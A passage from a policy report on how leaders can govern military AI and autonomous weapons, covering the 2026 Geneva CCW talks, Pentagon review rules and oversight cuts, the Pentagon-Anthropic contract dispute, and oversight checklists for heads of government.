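A battery commander can judge whether to switch a system to automatic, but cannot decide how much risk of war the country should accept. The commander may not know that a radar on the target list also sends data to a rival's nuclear warning network. Commanders also have an incentive to loosen the limits, because their superiors judge them on the current battle.

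A head of government can ban autonomy in some missions everywhere. Good candidates are choosing individual people to kill, firing on crewed ships or aircraft in peacetime, and attacking anything that may belong to a rival's nuclear forces. In each case, a mistake would have very serious consequences, and a person could usually make the decision in time. The Shenzhen understanding on "major" operations does not resolve any of these cases.

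A leader can order the military to update its rules, as Trump did in June. His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, required a review every year, and kept commanders accountable for how their forces use AI. It did not bar autonomous weapons from any mission. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places the directive at the centre of a wider debate, after American forces used AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline.

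Without a clear national rule, the limits may depend on a supplier's contract. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Trump's memorandum later ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A government has good reason to stop a company from switching off its weapons during a war, but once it has removed the company's limits on use, the government's own rules are the only limits left.

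Leaders also have to decide who may lift the limits in wartime. Under the 2023 directive, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of a new autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. For the closed missions, a president could keep the power to lift the limits and name one deputy to use it if the president is unreachable. Each permission could cover one type of weapon in one area and expire after 72 hours unless the president renews it. Ship captains should not need permission to turn on their missile defences, because their ships might sink before an answer came.

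The hardest case is a commander who has lost contact with the capital. Generals may want the limits to lapse automatically when this happens, so that jamming cannot paralyse their forces. That is reasonable for defence but dangerous for attack, because a commander who is cut off is the least likely to know whether a war has begun or just ended.

The United States may soon need an answer. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo has now set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The head of such a command would be a poor choice to hold the power to lift the limits, because that officer's job would be to get results from autonomous weapons.

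## Should the rules be a treaty, a declaration or national policy?

A president's limits on autonomous weapons apply to one country's forces, and the next president can drop them. Leaders who want rules that last longer or cover more countries can negotiate a binding treaty or sign a voluntary declaration. They can also argue that the existing laws of war are enough if each state enforces them at home. About 100 states support a treaty or would consider one. The United States and Russia oppose it, and in November 2026 they kept a UN conference in Geneva from opening negotiations.

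### The case for each route

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, have jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2023. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 they warned that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they want to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot predict. The ICRC would permit other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's missile defences, with limits on their targets and on where and when they operate.

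Supporters of a treaty say the laws of war were written on the assumption that a person would weigh each attack. A duty to take "feasible" precautions gives an engineer little idea of what a drone must be able to recognise before it fires. Supporters also want rules in place before these weapons become cheap and common, because governments rarely give up equipment their forces depend on.

The United States would largely leave controls to individual states, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons, whatever the technology, and a state can apply them through its own testing, training and legal reviews. If there must be an international text, Washington prefers voluntary guidelines. The best argument for this position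 is that a treaty is hard to amend. A definition that diplomats write in 2027 could soon be out of date or ban a weapon that turns out to kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would.

Russia also says that existing law is enough, but gives more weight to its own defence. In a 2024 paper cited by JURIST, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Diplomats told the Guardian that in Geneva the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept, while the Russians were deliberately wasting time. An American president might therefore accept a text that leaves Pentagon policy unchanged. Russia, which is using such drones in a war, probably gains more from having no text.

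### What happened in Geneva?

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. From 2024 to September 2026, a group of government experts worked on autonomous weapons. Its task was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). Treaty supporters wanted the Review Conference of 16–21 November to start negotiations based on those elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

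On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution urging the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine abstained, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. But an "instrument" can be voluntary, so not all of the 163 were voting for a treaty. A better measure of support for a treaty is the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted during the conference, though that figure includes states that were merely open to binding rules. The October vote also shows a change in American policy, since in 2023 the United States was among 164 states that supported an earlier, milder resolution, which mainly asked Guterres for a report.

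The table shows what the main military powers and some of their allies wanted in Geneva. Most of it comes from what diplomats told the Guardian and Politico, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) and Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

| State | Position in Geneva | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
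| United States | Five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines | It had already accepted the experts' report in September. |
| Russia | No "negotiations" of any kind | Its diplomats reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to any. |
| China | Willing to consider a protocol | It would ban very few real weapons. |
| Israel | Against binding rules | It has made autonomous weapons such as the Harpy for decades. |
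| Ukraine | Willing to consider a protocol | It relies on drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. |
| Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Against binding rules | All four are close American allies or partners, and some export drones. |
| France | A text with binding and non-binding parts | In October it had joined 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate. |
| Germany | An "international instrument", without insisting on a binding protocol | It had joined the same call. |

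China could sign the kind of ban it supports without giving up any drones. In papers it submitted to the convention in 2018 and 2022, China described the weapons it would prohibit as lethal, free of human intervention for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways people do not expect. Hardly any real weapon has all five features, since no army wants one that it cannot switch off.

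Russia started stalling before the conference began. The European Union attends as an observer and has used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The week before the conference, Russia demanded limits on when observers could speak, and two smaller meetings under the convention ended without an agreed agenda, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. On the Monday, Russia blocked the conference's agenda too, so delegates negotiated informally behind closed doors.

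*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft then grew weaker. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Friday's draft offered a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, treaty supporters gave up the protocol and then the presumption that there would be one. At about two in the morning, they were still asking states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters had feared leaving with nothing.

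Under the final mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether the result is binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, expects the group to work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

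The new mandate is slightly stronger on paper than the old one, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, not just its elements. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that convention five years later. But Russia, which wanted the cybercrime treaty, does not want this one, and in 2028 it will be able to block the result for the same reasons as in 2026.

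### Why was one objection enough?

The General Assembly decides by voting, while in the CCW the president by practice asks whether any state objects, and a single objection blocks the decision. This rule covers the agenda as well as the substance, so a state can use up a five-day meeting by objecting to the agenda, without arguing against a treaty. The objecting state also gains bargaining power as the deadline approaches, because the other states want the meeting to produce a result.

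A CCW protocol binds only the states that choose to join it, so Russia and the United States could have ignored the outcome of negotiations instead of blocking them. They probably care about more than being legally bound, because a protocol would give journalists, courts and allied parliaments a standard by which to judge them, and might put off some buyers of their weapons.

Consensus has sometimes worked. In 1995 the convention's members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined, though they gave up little by joining. Smaller states have also benefited from the consensus rule. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states blocked it because they had already agreed on a much stricter treaty elsewhere.

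### Voluntary declarations are losing support

The main voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. States that endorse it promise to test their systems throughout their service life, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Supporters like it because it covers all military AI, including decision-support systems that a treaty on weapons would probably miss, and because governments could adopt it in months. By the time Biden left office, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Austria endorsed it and still campaigned for a treaty.

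There is no public sign that the Trump administration has withdrawn from the declaration. But it has shown little interest in similar texts, so other governments cannot safely assume it still regards the US endorsement as a promise.

Support has declined over a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments endorsed a general call to action, including the United States and China. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, and both the United States and China refused. The signatories included Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which is fighting with autonomous systems. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After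 Beijing* (2026), an opinion article, therefore goes too far in dismissing them as states without the computing power or data to cause a global catastrophe. But a declaration that neither the United States nor China will sign cannot reassure either country about the other.

The refusal to sign even a non-binding list also weakens the usual argument for voluntary rules, that great powers will accept them because they give up so little by doing so. It suggests that the objection is partly to the idea of outside rules, which Trump also rejected in Shenzhen.

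### What did the landmine and cluster munition treaties achieve?

States have twice given up on consensus in the CCW and written a treaty elsewhere. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed on limits on landmines that many governments thought far too weak. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing state to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa within 14 months. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States left after failing to get an exception for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

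Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After CCW states failed in November 2006 to agree to negotiate, Norway invited willing states to talks, and they adopted a ban 15 months after their first meeting. In Geneva, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, cited those 15 months when she rejected the American request for five years.

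The United States, Russia and China joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Even so, parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States refused to sign that treaty but almost stopped using anti-personnel mines. The last American maker of cluster munitions ended production in 2016, saying that political approval for exports was hard to get. Treaties like these can therefore change the behaviour of states that stay out, at least while those states have little need for the weapon.

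That influence has since proved limited in war. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, both sides have fired cluster munitions, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both kinds of weapon. Treaties that Russia has not joined are hardest to keep for the countries that border it. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, and by the end of February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports new threats to buy cluster munitions this year.

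### Would a treaty make war between the great powers less likely?

A treaty that the United States, China and Russia refuse to join would do little directly to prevent a war between them. Even if they joined, the treaty that campaigners want might not cover the incidents most likely to start such a war. It is mainly meant to protect civilians and soldiers from machines that target people, but a clash between great powers is more likely to begin with a machine attacking a ship, a radar or a computer network.

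In the reef collision example, a ban on weapons that target people would not cover A's uncrewed boat, which was built to target vessels. A ban on unpredictable weapons might cover it, but A's admiral could reply that the boat followed its rules when it fired back. The ICRC's proposed limits on area and time would help most, since they could have kept an armed boat away from the reef or made it hold fire there. The treaty would not cover the jamming of B's radar, because a commander ordered it on the advice of software.

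A treaty could still have indirect effects. American allies that joined might refuse to let some weapons operate from their ports, or might buy only drones with certain safeguards, which would give manufacturers a reason to build those safeguards in for all customers. Shared definitions would make later talks between Washington and Beijing easier. But the landmine ban offers only limited encouragement, because many officers believe that autonomous weapons could decide a war between great powers, which landmines were never going to do. Public anger over landmines also depended on photographs of injured children and the mines that hurt them. Violations involving autonomous weapons would be much harder to expose, because a crater does not show whether a person or a program chose the target.

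For relations between the great powers, a narrow agreement they would join is more useful than a broad one without them. In Geneva the United States pointed out that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week. This was partly an excuse for avoiding binding rules, but the two leaders can settle how their own vessels behave near each other faster than 128 states can. The treaty's supporters make a good point that a bilateral deal would do nothing for people in Sudan or Gaza. Leaders who care about both problems will need both kinds of agreement.

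### What can smaller states do?

Middle and smaller powers can start a treaty process without the great powers, as Canada and Norway did. The head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, has urged Norway and others to prepare one now. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty text by majority vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. This route would also include the more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW. Egypt is one of them, and on the last day in Geneva its delegates shouted at the chair over the exclusion of such countries.

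China would probably stay out of a process outside the CCW, and France and Germany might too, though all three might accept a weaker text inside it. Supporters would have to choose between strict rules for perhaps 100 states and loose rules for nearly all states. Strict rules are better if the aim is to stop autonomous weapons that target people from becoming normal, but loose rules may be more useful to a country that mainly fears an accident between its neighbours' navies.

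Smaller states also have power as arms buyers and hosts of foreign bases. Most of them buy drones instead of designing them, and a group of buyers could demand the same features from every supplier, such as a limit on where the weapon can operate and a record of who approved each attack. A country that hosts a foreign base can set conditions on the autonomous systems launched from it. Japan and the Philippines, for example, would be close to any clash between China and the United States, and have strong reasons to ask what an American drone boat is allowed to do after it loses contact.

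Smaller powers can propose practical rules that great powers would be reluctant to accept from each other. In 2014, 21 navies from around the Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. A member such as Australia, Indonesia or Singapore could propose adding a section on uncrewed vessels. Beijing might find this easier to accept than an American draft, and the navies already practise the code together.

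Treaty supporters should decide well before 2028 what they will do if the Geneva talks fail. If they announce a date and a host country for separate negotiations, Russia and the United States will know that they can no longer prevent a treaty by blocking the Geneva talks, and may prefer to help write it.

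## How should leaders oversee their own armed forces' AI?

Even without a treaty, leaders can check their country's existing weapons, and they don't need to trust or tell a rival to do it. In the reef collision example, A's navy could have cut the boat's radio link on a test range and fired warning shots near it. The boat would have fired back, and the admiral could have changed its rules months before any crisis.

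Such checks reduce the danger even if the rival does nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A's machines cause two dangerous incidents a decade and country B's cause two more. If A halves its own, the two countries face three incidents a decade instead of four. The checks also make A's weapons more useful, because a drone that strays or attacks the wrong ship is of little use in a war. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact with it, as Depp and Scharre recall in War on the Rocks. Near a tense border, the same fault could have sent it into a rival's airspace.

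### Do internal checks cost too much speed?

Testing takes time, and enemy drones may attack before it is finished. A soldier whose base is under attack may well be safer with an imperfect gun this month than with a thoroughly tested one next year. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not put up with "slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat moved so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). In his June memorandum on military AI, Donald Trump also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption.

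In Ukraine, both sides change their drones and jamming equipment every few weeks, so a six-month test could certify a weapon for conditions that no longer exist. That is a good reason to run short, repeated tests, which engineers can partly automate, but a weaker reason to skip testing, since a drone that fails against new jamming is a problem for the side that launched it.

There is little evidence that the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons has slowed anything down. In 2019, seven years after the review began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a trade news site, that no weapon had been required to go through it. The review may still have done unseen harm if engineers avoided designs that would trigger it. But it exempts most of the supervised base defences for which the case for speed is strongest.

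### What does a fail-safe review examine?

Nuclear forces have the oldest model for this kind of self-examination. In 1990 Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead an outside committee on the safeguards around American nuclear weapons. Its report is mostly secret, but one known result is that in the late 1990s the navy fitted locks that kept submarine crews from launching their missiles without a code from outside the vessel. Crews had previously been physically able to launch without one.

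In a fail-safe review, reviewers first identify every system that could affect a launch, including weapons, warning sensors, communications and the people who run them. They then work out how each part could contribute to a launch that no leader wanted. A crew might act without authority, a sensor might report a false attack, or a hacker might forge a message. Technical teams try to cause these failures under controlled conditions. The reviewers then recommend changes, and someone has to check later whether the armed forces made them.

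The people who run a nuclear force should supply the facts but not lead the review, because they would be judging their own work. A better panel would include retired commanders, engineers and security specialists who have access to secrets but no current responsibility for the system. Shanahan would add experts from technology companies and universities. He also wants the studies to cover ordinary intelligence software and conventional weapons, and to rank possible AI failures from the most likely to the most dangerous. He thinks no simulation can capture the whole American command system in a crisis, so reviewers also need exercises, though exercises alone are not enough.

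Some safeguards that keep a nuclear weapon from firing without an order could also keep it from firing when a legitimate order arrives. Nuclear commanders have good reason to object to these, because a weapon that can't be relied on to fire will not deter anyone. The navy long resisted locks because a submarine might be out of contact if the capital were destroyed. A review therefore can't just recommend every possible barrier, and the president has to decide how to balance the risk of unauthorized firing against the risk that a weapon fails to fire when ordered.

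In its defence act for 2022, Congress ordered a new independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, their command systems and the systems that warn of attack. The Pentagon promised in 2022 to commission it. No detailed findings are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers looked at the software that analysts use to prepare intelligence reports. The government can reasonably keep particular flaws secret, but it could still publish the scope of the review, the date it finished and the share of its recommendations the armed forces have carried out.

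Sam Nunn and Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, have urged every nuclear-armed state to hold its own review. Both men have led the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. No other nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have held a comparable review. A state that announced one would reveal few secrets and would show its rivals that its leaders take accidents seriously, though not that its weapons are safe.

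### How does the Pentagon approve an autonomous weapon?

For other weapons, the main American procedure is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. Officials first have to decide whether a system is an autonomous weapon, since semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. The Department of Defense also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

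Which of these categories a weapon falls into can depend on a radio link. If the boat at the reef were American and an operator were watching it, it could defend itself without having gone through senior review. If it were intended to keep firing after losing contact, it should need approval, because nobody would be supervising it. A programme manager who assumed that the link would always work could overlook the need for approval.

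Every other autonomous weapon needs approval twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they are deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Whether the department should build it |
| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Whether the forces should receive it |
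| After a substantial change | The same officials, at both stages again | Whether the earlier approval still applies |

A substantial change can be a new algorithm, mission, environment or set of targets, or an enemy countermeasure that the earlier review did not consider. The directive sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", which makes it harder to apply to software that engineers update every month.

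Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely and would have limited effects. They must retest it after changes. The armed services do most of this work, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an independent office inside the Pentagon, oversees the standards. That office approves test plans only for the largest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee. A cheap drone bought by the thousand could fall outside both groups.

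Lawyers also review each weapon. Until Congress or the public learns how often the deputy secretary waives the senior review for urgent military needs, outsiders can't tell whether waivers are rare or routine. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon had not directly ruled it out. Projects under development, such as autonomous armed jet skis, could soon test the review procedure.

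### Has the procedure changed in 2026?

The updated directive was due on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of it, though the Pentagon could have issued it without an announcement. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, so some members may know more than the public does. The latest version of the directive that outsiders can read is from 2023, and it may no longer describe what officials do.

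Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum, worried that a hurried revision would shorten testing or weaken commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an American weapon to turn a host country against US bases (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Test plans rarely cover that last danger, because most testers check whether a weapon works without considering who would benefit if it failed.

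The offices that would check these systems have shrunk. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office from more than 90 staff to 46, arguing that much of its work duplicated that of others. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. The services can still run their own tests, but they have a conflict of interest because they also want the weapons.

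Hegseth had already replaced the top lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. A month later, news organisations reported that the Pentagon was moving to close the offices that helped commanders avoid harming civilians. The military must still review weapons and obey the laws of war, but a lawyer who has seen superiors lose their jobs may be slower to object, and commanders have fewer specialists to consult about a doubtful target.

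An October audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending for Congress, supports the same conclusion. According to Bureaucracy Times' summary, *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), the audit found that the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed, nearly half of the plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

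The memorandum contains orders that could strengthen oversight. It gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and it called for a test range if Congress funds one. These orders are specific enough for Congress to ask whether officials met them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as lip service, and may prove right.

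*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes another of Hegseth's orders, which created a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. A single manager can make it easier to find out who is responsible for a bad drone, but it would be a mistake to let that manager also decide whether the drone had passed its tests.

### What is known about other countries?

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Britain, France, China and Russia are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but their military lawyers review weapons under national policy. A reviewer asks whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets. For AI, the answer to the last question depends on test results, and an update to the system can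 make that answer out of date.

| State | Known internal checks | Scrutiny from outside the armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rules from 2024 require defence organisations to name a senior officer for responsible AI. | Parliamentary committees question ministers and publish their findings. |
| France | A defence ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted more limited autonomy. | Parliament holds hearings, though the president has wide power over the armed forces. |
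| Israel | Military lawyers review weapons and advise on targets. | A state comptroller audits the army, and the Supreme Court hears petitions about its methods. |
| China | The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, controls the armed forces through party and inspection bodies. | No legislature, court or newspaper independent of the Communist Party |
| Russia | The defence ministry has an AI department, and has told other governments that it has internal rules for AI weapons. | Very little. A 2022 law punishes people who "discredit" the armed forces. |

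Formal checks can miss a lot, even in a democracy. Most of what the public knows about Israel's Lavender targeting system came from intelligence officers who spoke to journalists. Britain publishes its rules but not its legal reviews or test results, so its publications don't show whether officers followed the rules.

China's leaders have strong reason to keep control of military AI, because the Communist Party's power depends on an army that obeys it. They also have reason to distrust the reports they receive. In July 2023 the armed forces' equipment department asked the public for evidence of corruption in military purchasing since 2017. An officer who takes bribes for bad equipment might also falsify a test of an AI weapon. Investigators may catch him, but the party would probably not tell foreigners what they found.

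Outsiders cannot know how often Chinese or Russian weapons fail their tests, who can overrule a failed test, or whether an officer who reports a malfunction is thanked or punished. The lack of public accidents in either country is little evidence that its weapons are safe. Some American information is also unavailable, including the classified annex that Trump's memorandum called for. A leader should therefore plan for the possibility that a rival's weapons will malfunction, but should not assume that the rival has no safeguards.

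### What can legislatures do?

Legislatures can make oversight last longer than one government. In the United States, Congress has required yearly reports until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in AGORA's collection of AI laws and bills, would also require waivers to be reported. Lawmakers receive such reports only after officials have acted, and may not be free to discuss them.

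The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on 10 June 2026, when it approved its draft of the defence act for 2027. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would make the directive's review a legal requirement. People would have to be able to intervene or stop the weapons, which would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted much of this from a Democratic bill, so the proposals have some support in both parties.

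Records of target selection would be especially useful because investigators could use them to find out whether a drone misread an image or followed a bad order. But the draft gives more work to the test office that the budget request would shrink, and requiring tests would accomplish little if the office lacked the staff to run them. Congress was still working on the final act in early December.

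### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can also limit what armed forces do with AI through their terms of sale. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but still barred them from using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

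Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as the appeals court described it. In January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use it for Pentagon work either.

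The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and commanders, not a company, should decide how to fight within the law. Officials said they had no plans for the uses that Anthropic feared, and that existing rules covered them. Government lawyers also warned that the company might disable or alter its model during an operation it disapproved of.

Anthropic replied that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally purchased data into a detailed picture of someone's life. It denied that it could switch off a model running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

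The Pentagon and its AI supplier disagreed less about what the Pentagon should do than about who should decide it. The Pentagon has the better general argument, because voters can remove a president but not a software company's board. A supplier's limits also stop applying when the government buys from someone else. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and gone to a competitor without also labelling the company a security risk, a penalty that other suppliers will remember.

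Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts because officials had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in Pentagon systems was a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

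On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Secretary Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

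These cases are about purchasing powers, so a final ruling for either side would not settle whether a language model is safe enough to guide a weapon. Courts are also poorly placed to decide that, because judges usually hear disputes long after the design decisions are made and defer to the executive on military matters.

Trump's June memorandum extends the argument to other suppliers by ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording is narrower in one respect, because it stops suppliers from being able to disable or secretly change a system, which is different from agreeing in advance what the system is for.

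The dispute could also make military AI harder to oversee. A model's developer often knows its weaknesses best, but may hesitate to report them if the customer could treat a warning as disloyalty. Contracts could forbid remote shutdowns but require developers to report dangerous faults. They could also protect developers who make such reports.

### What could a head of government ask for?

A president or prime minister cannot inspect software, but can ask for five things and notice when the answers are late or vague.

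1. An inventory. It should list weapons, decision-support systems and cyber agents, and record what each one connects to and what it does when it loses contact. The Pentagon counted at least 685 AI projects in 2021, so the leader should see a short list of those that could start a clash with a rival or affect a nuclear decision.
2. A named person for each system on that short list. This officer should have the power to withdraw the system, and should sign again after every major update. A committee is harder to question after an accident.
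3. Independent tests. The testers should not report to the people buying or using the weapon, and they should choose some of the conditions themselves, such as bad weather, jamming or a fishing boat in the wrong place. If a minister overrules a failed test, the leader should receive both sides' reasons in writing.
4. Incident reports that reach the leader. In August 2007 an American crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. A serious AI incident should reach the leader's office within hours, even if the facts are incomplete. Near misses can go into a monthly summary, and people who report their own mistakes promptly should have some protection from punishment. Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response", but none of its published orders uses the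 term.
5. Exercises in which the AI is wrong. Organisers could insert a false missile launcher into the intelligence, or a fake recording of a rival leader, without telling the participants. They should measure how long the staff take to notice and whether anyone dares to interrupt the briefing. In a 1982 nuclear exercise, a former secretary of state played the president while Ronald Reagan watched. For this one, the leader should play the part in person.

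## Can leaders limit the spread of military AI?

A government can test its own weapons thoroughly and still face the same technology in the hands of a rival, a smaller state or a militia. Export controls have slowed the spread of advanced chips, which few companies can make. But armed groups on several continents already have cheap drones, and nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published it.

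### What spreads, and how easily?

Data-centre chips are the easiest to control because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest circuits. Smugglers still get some through. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

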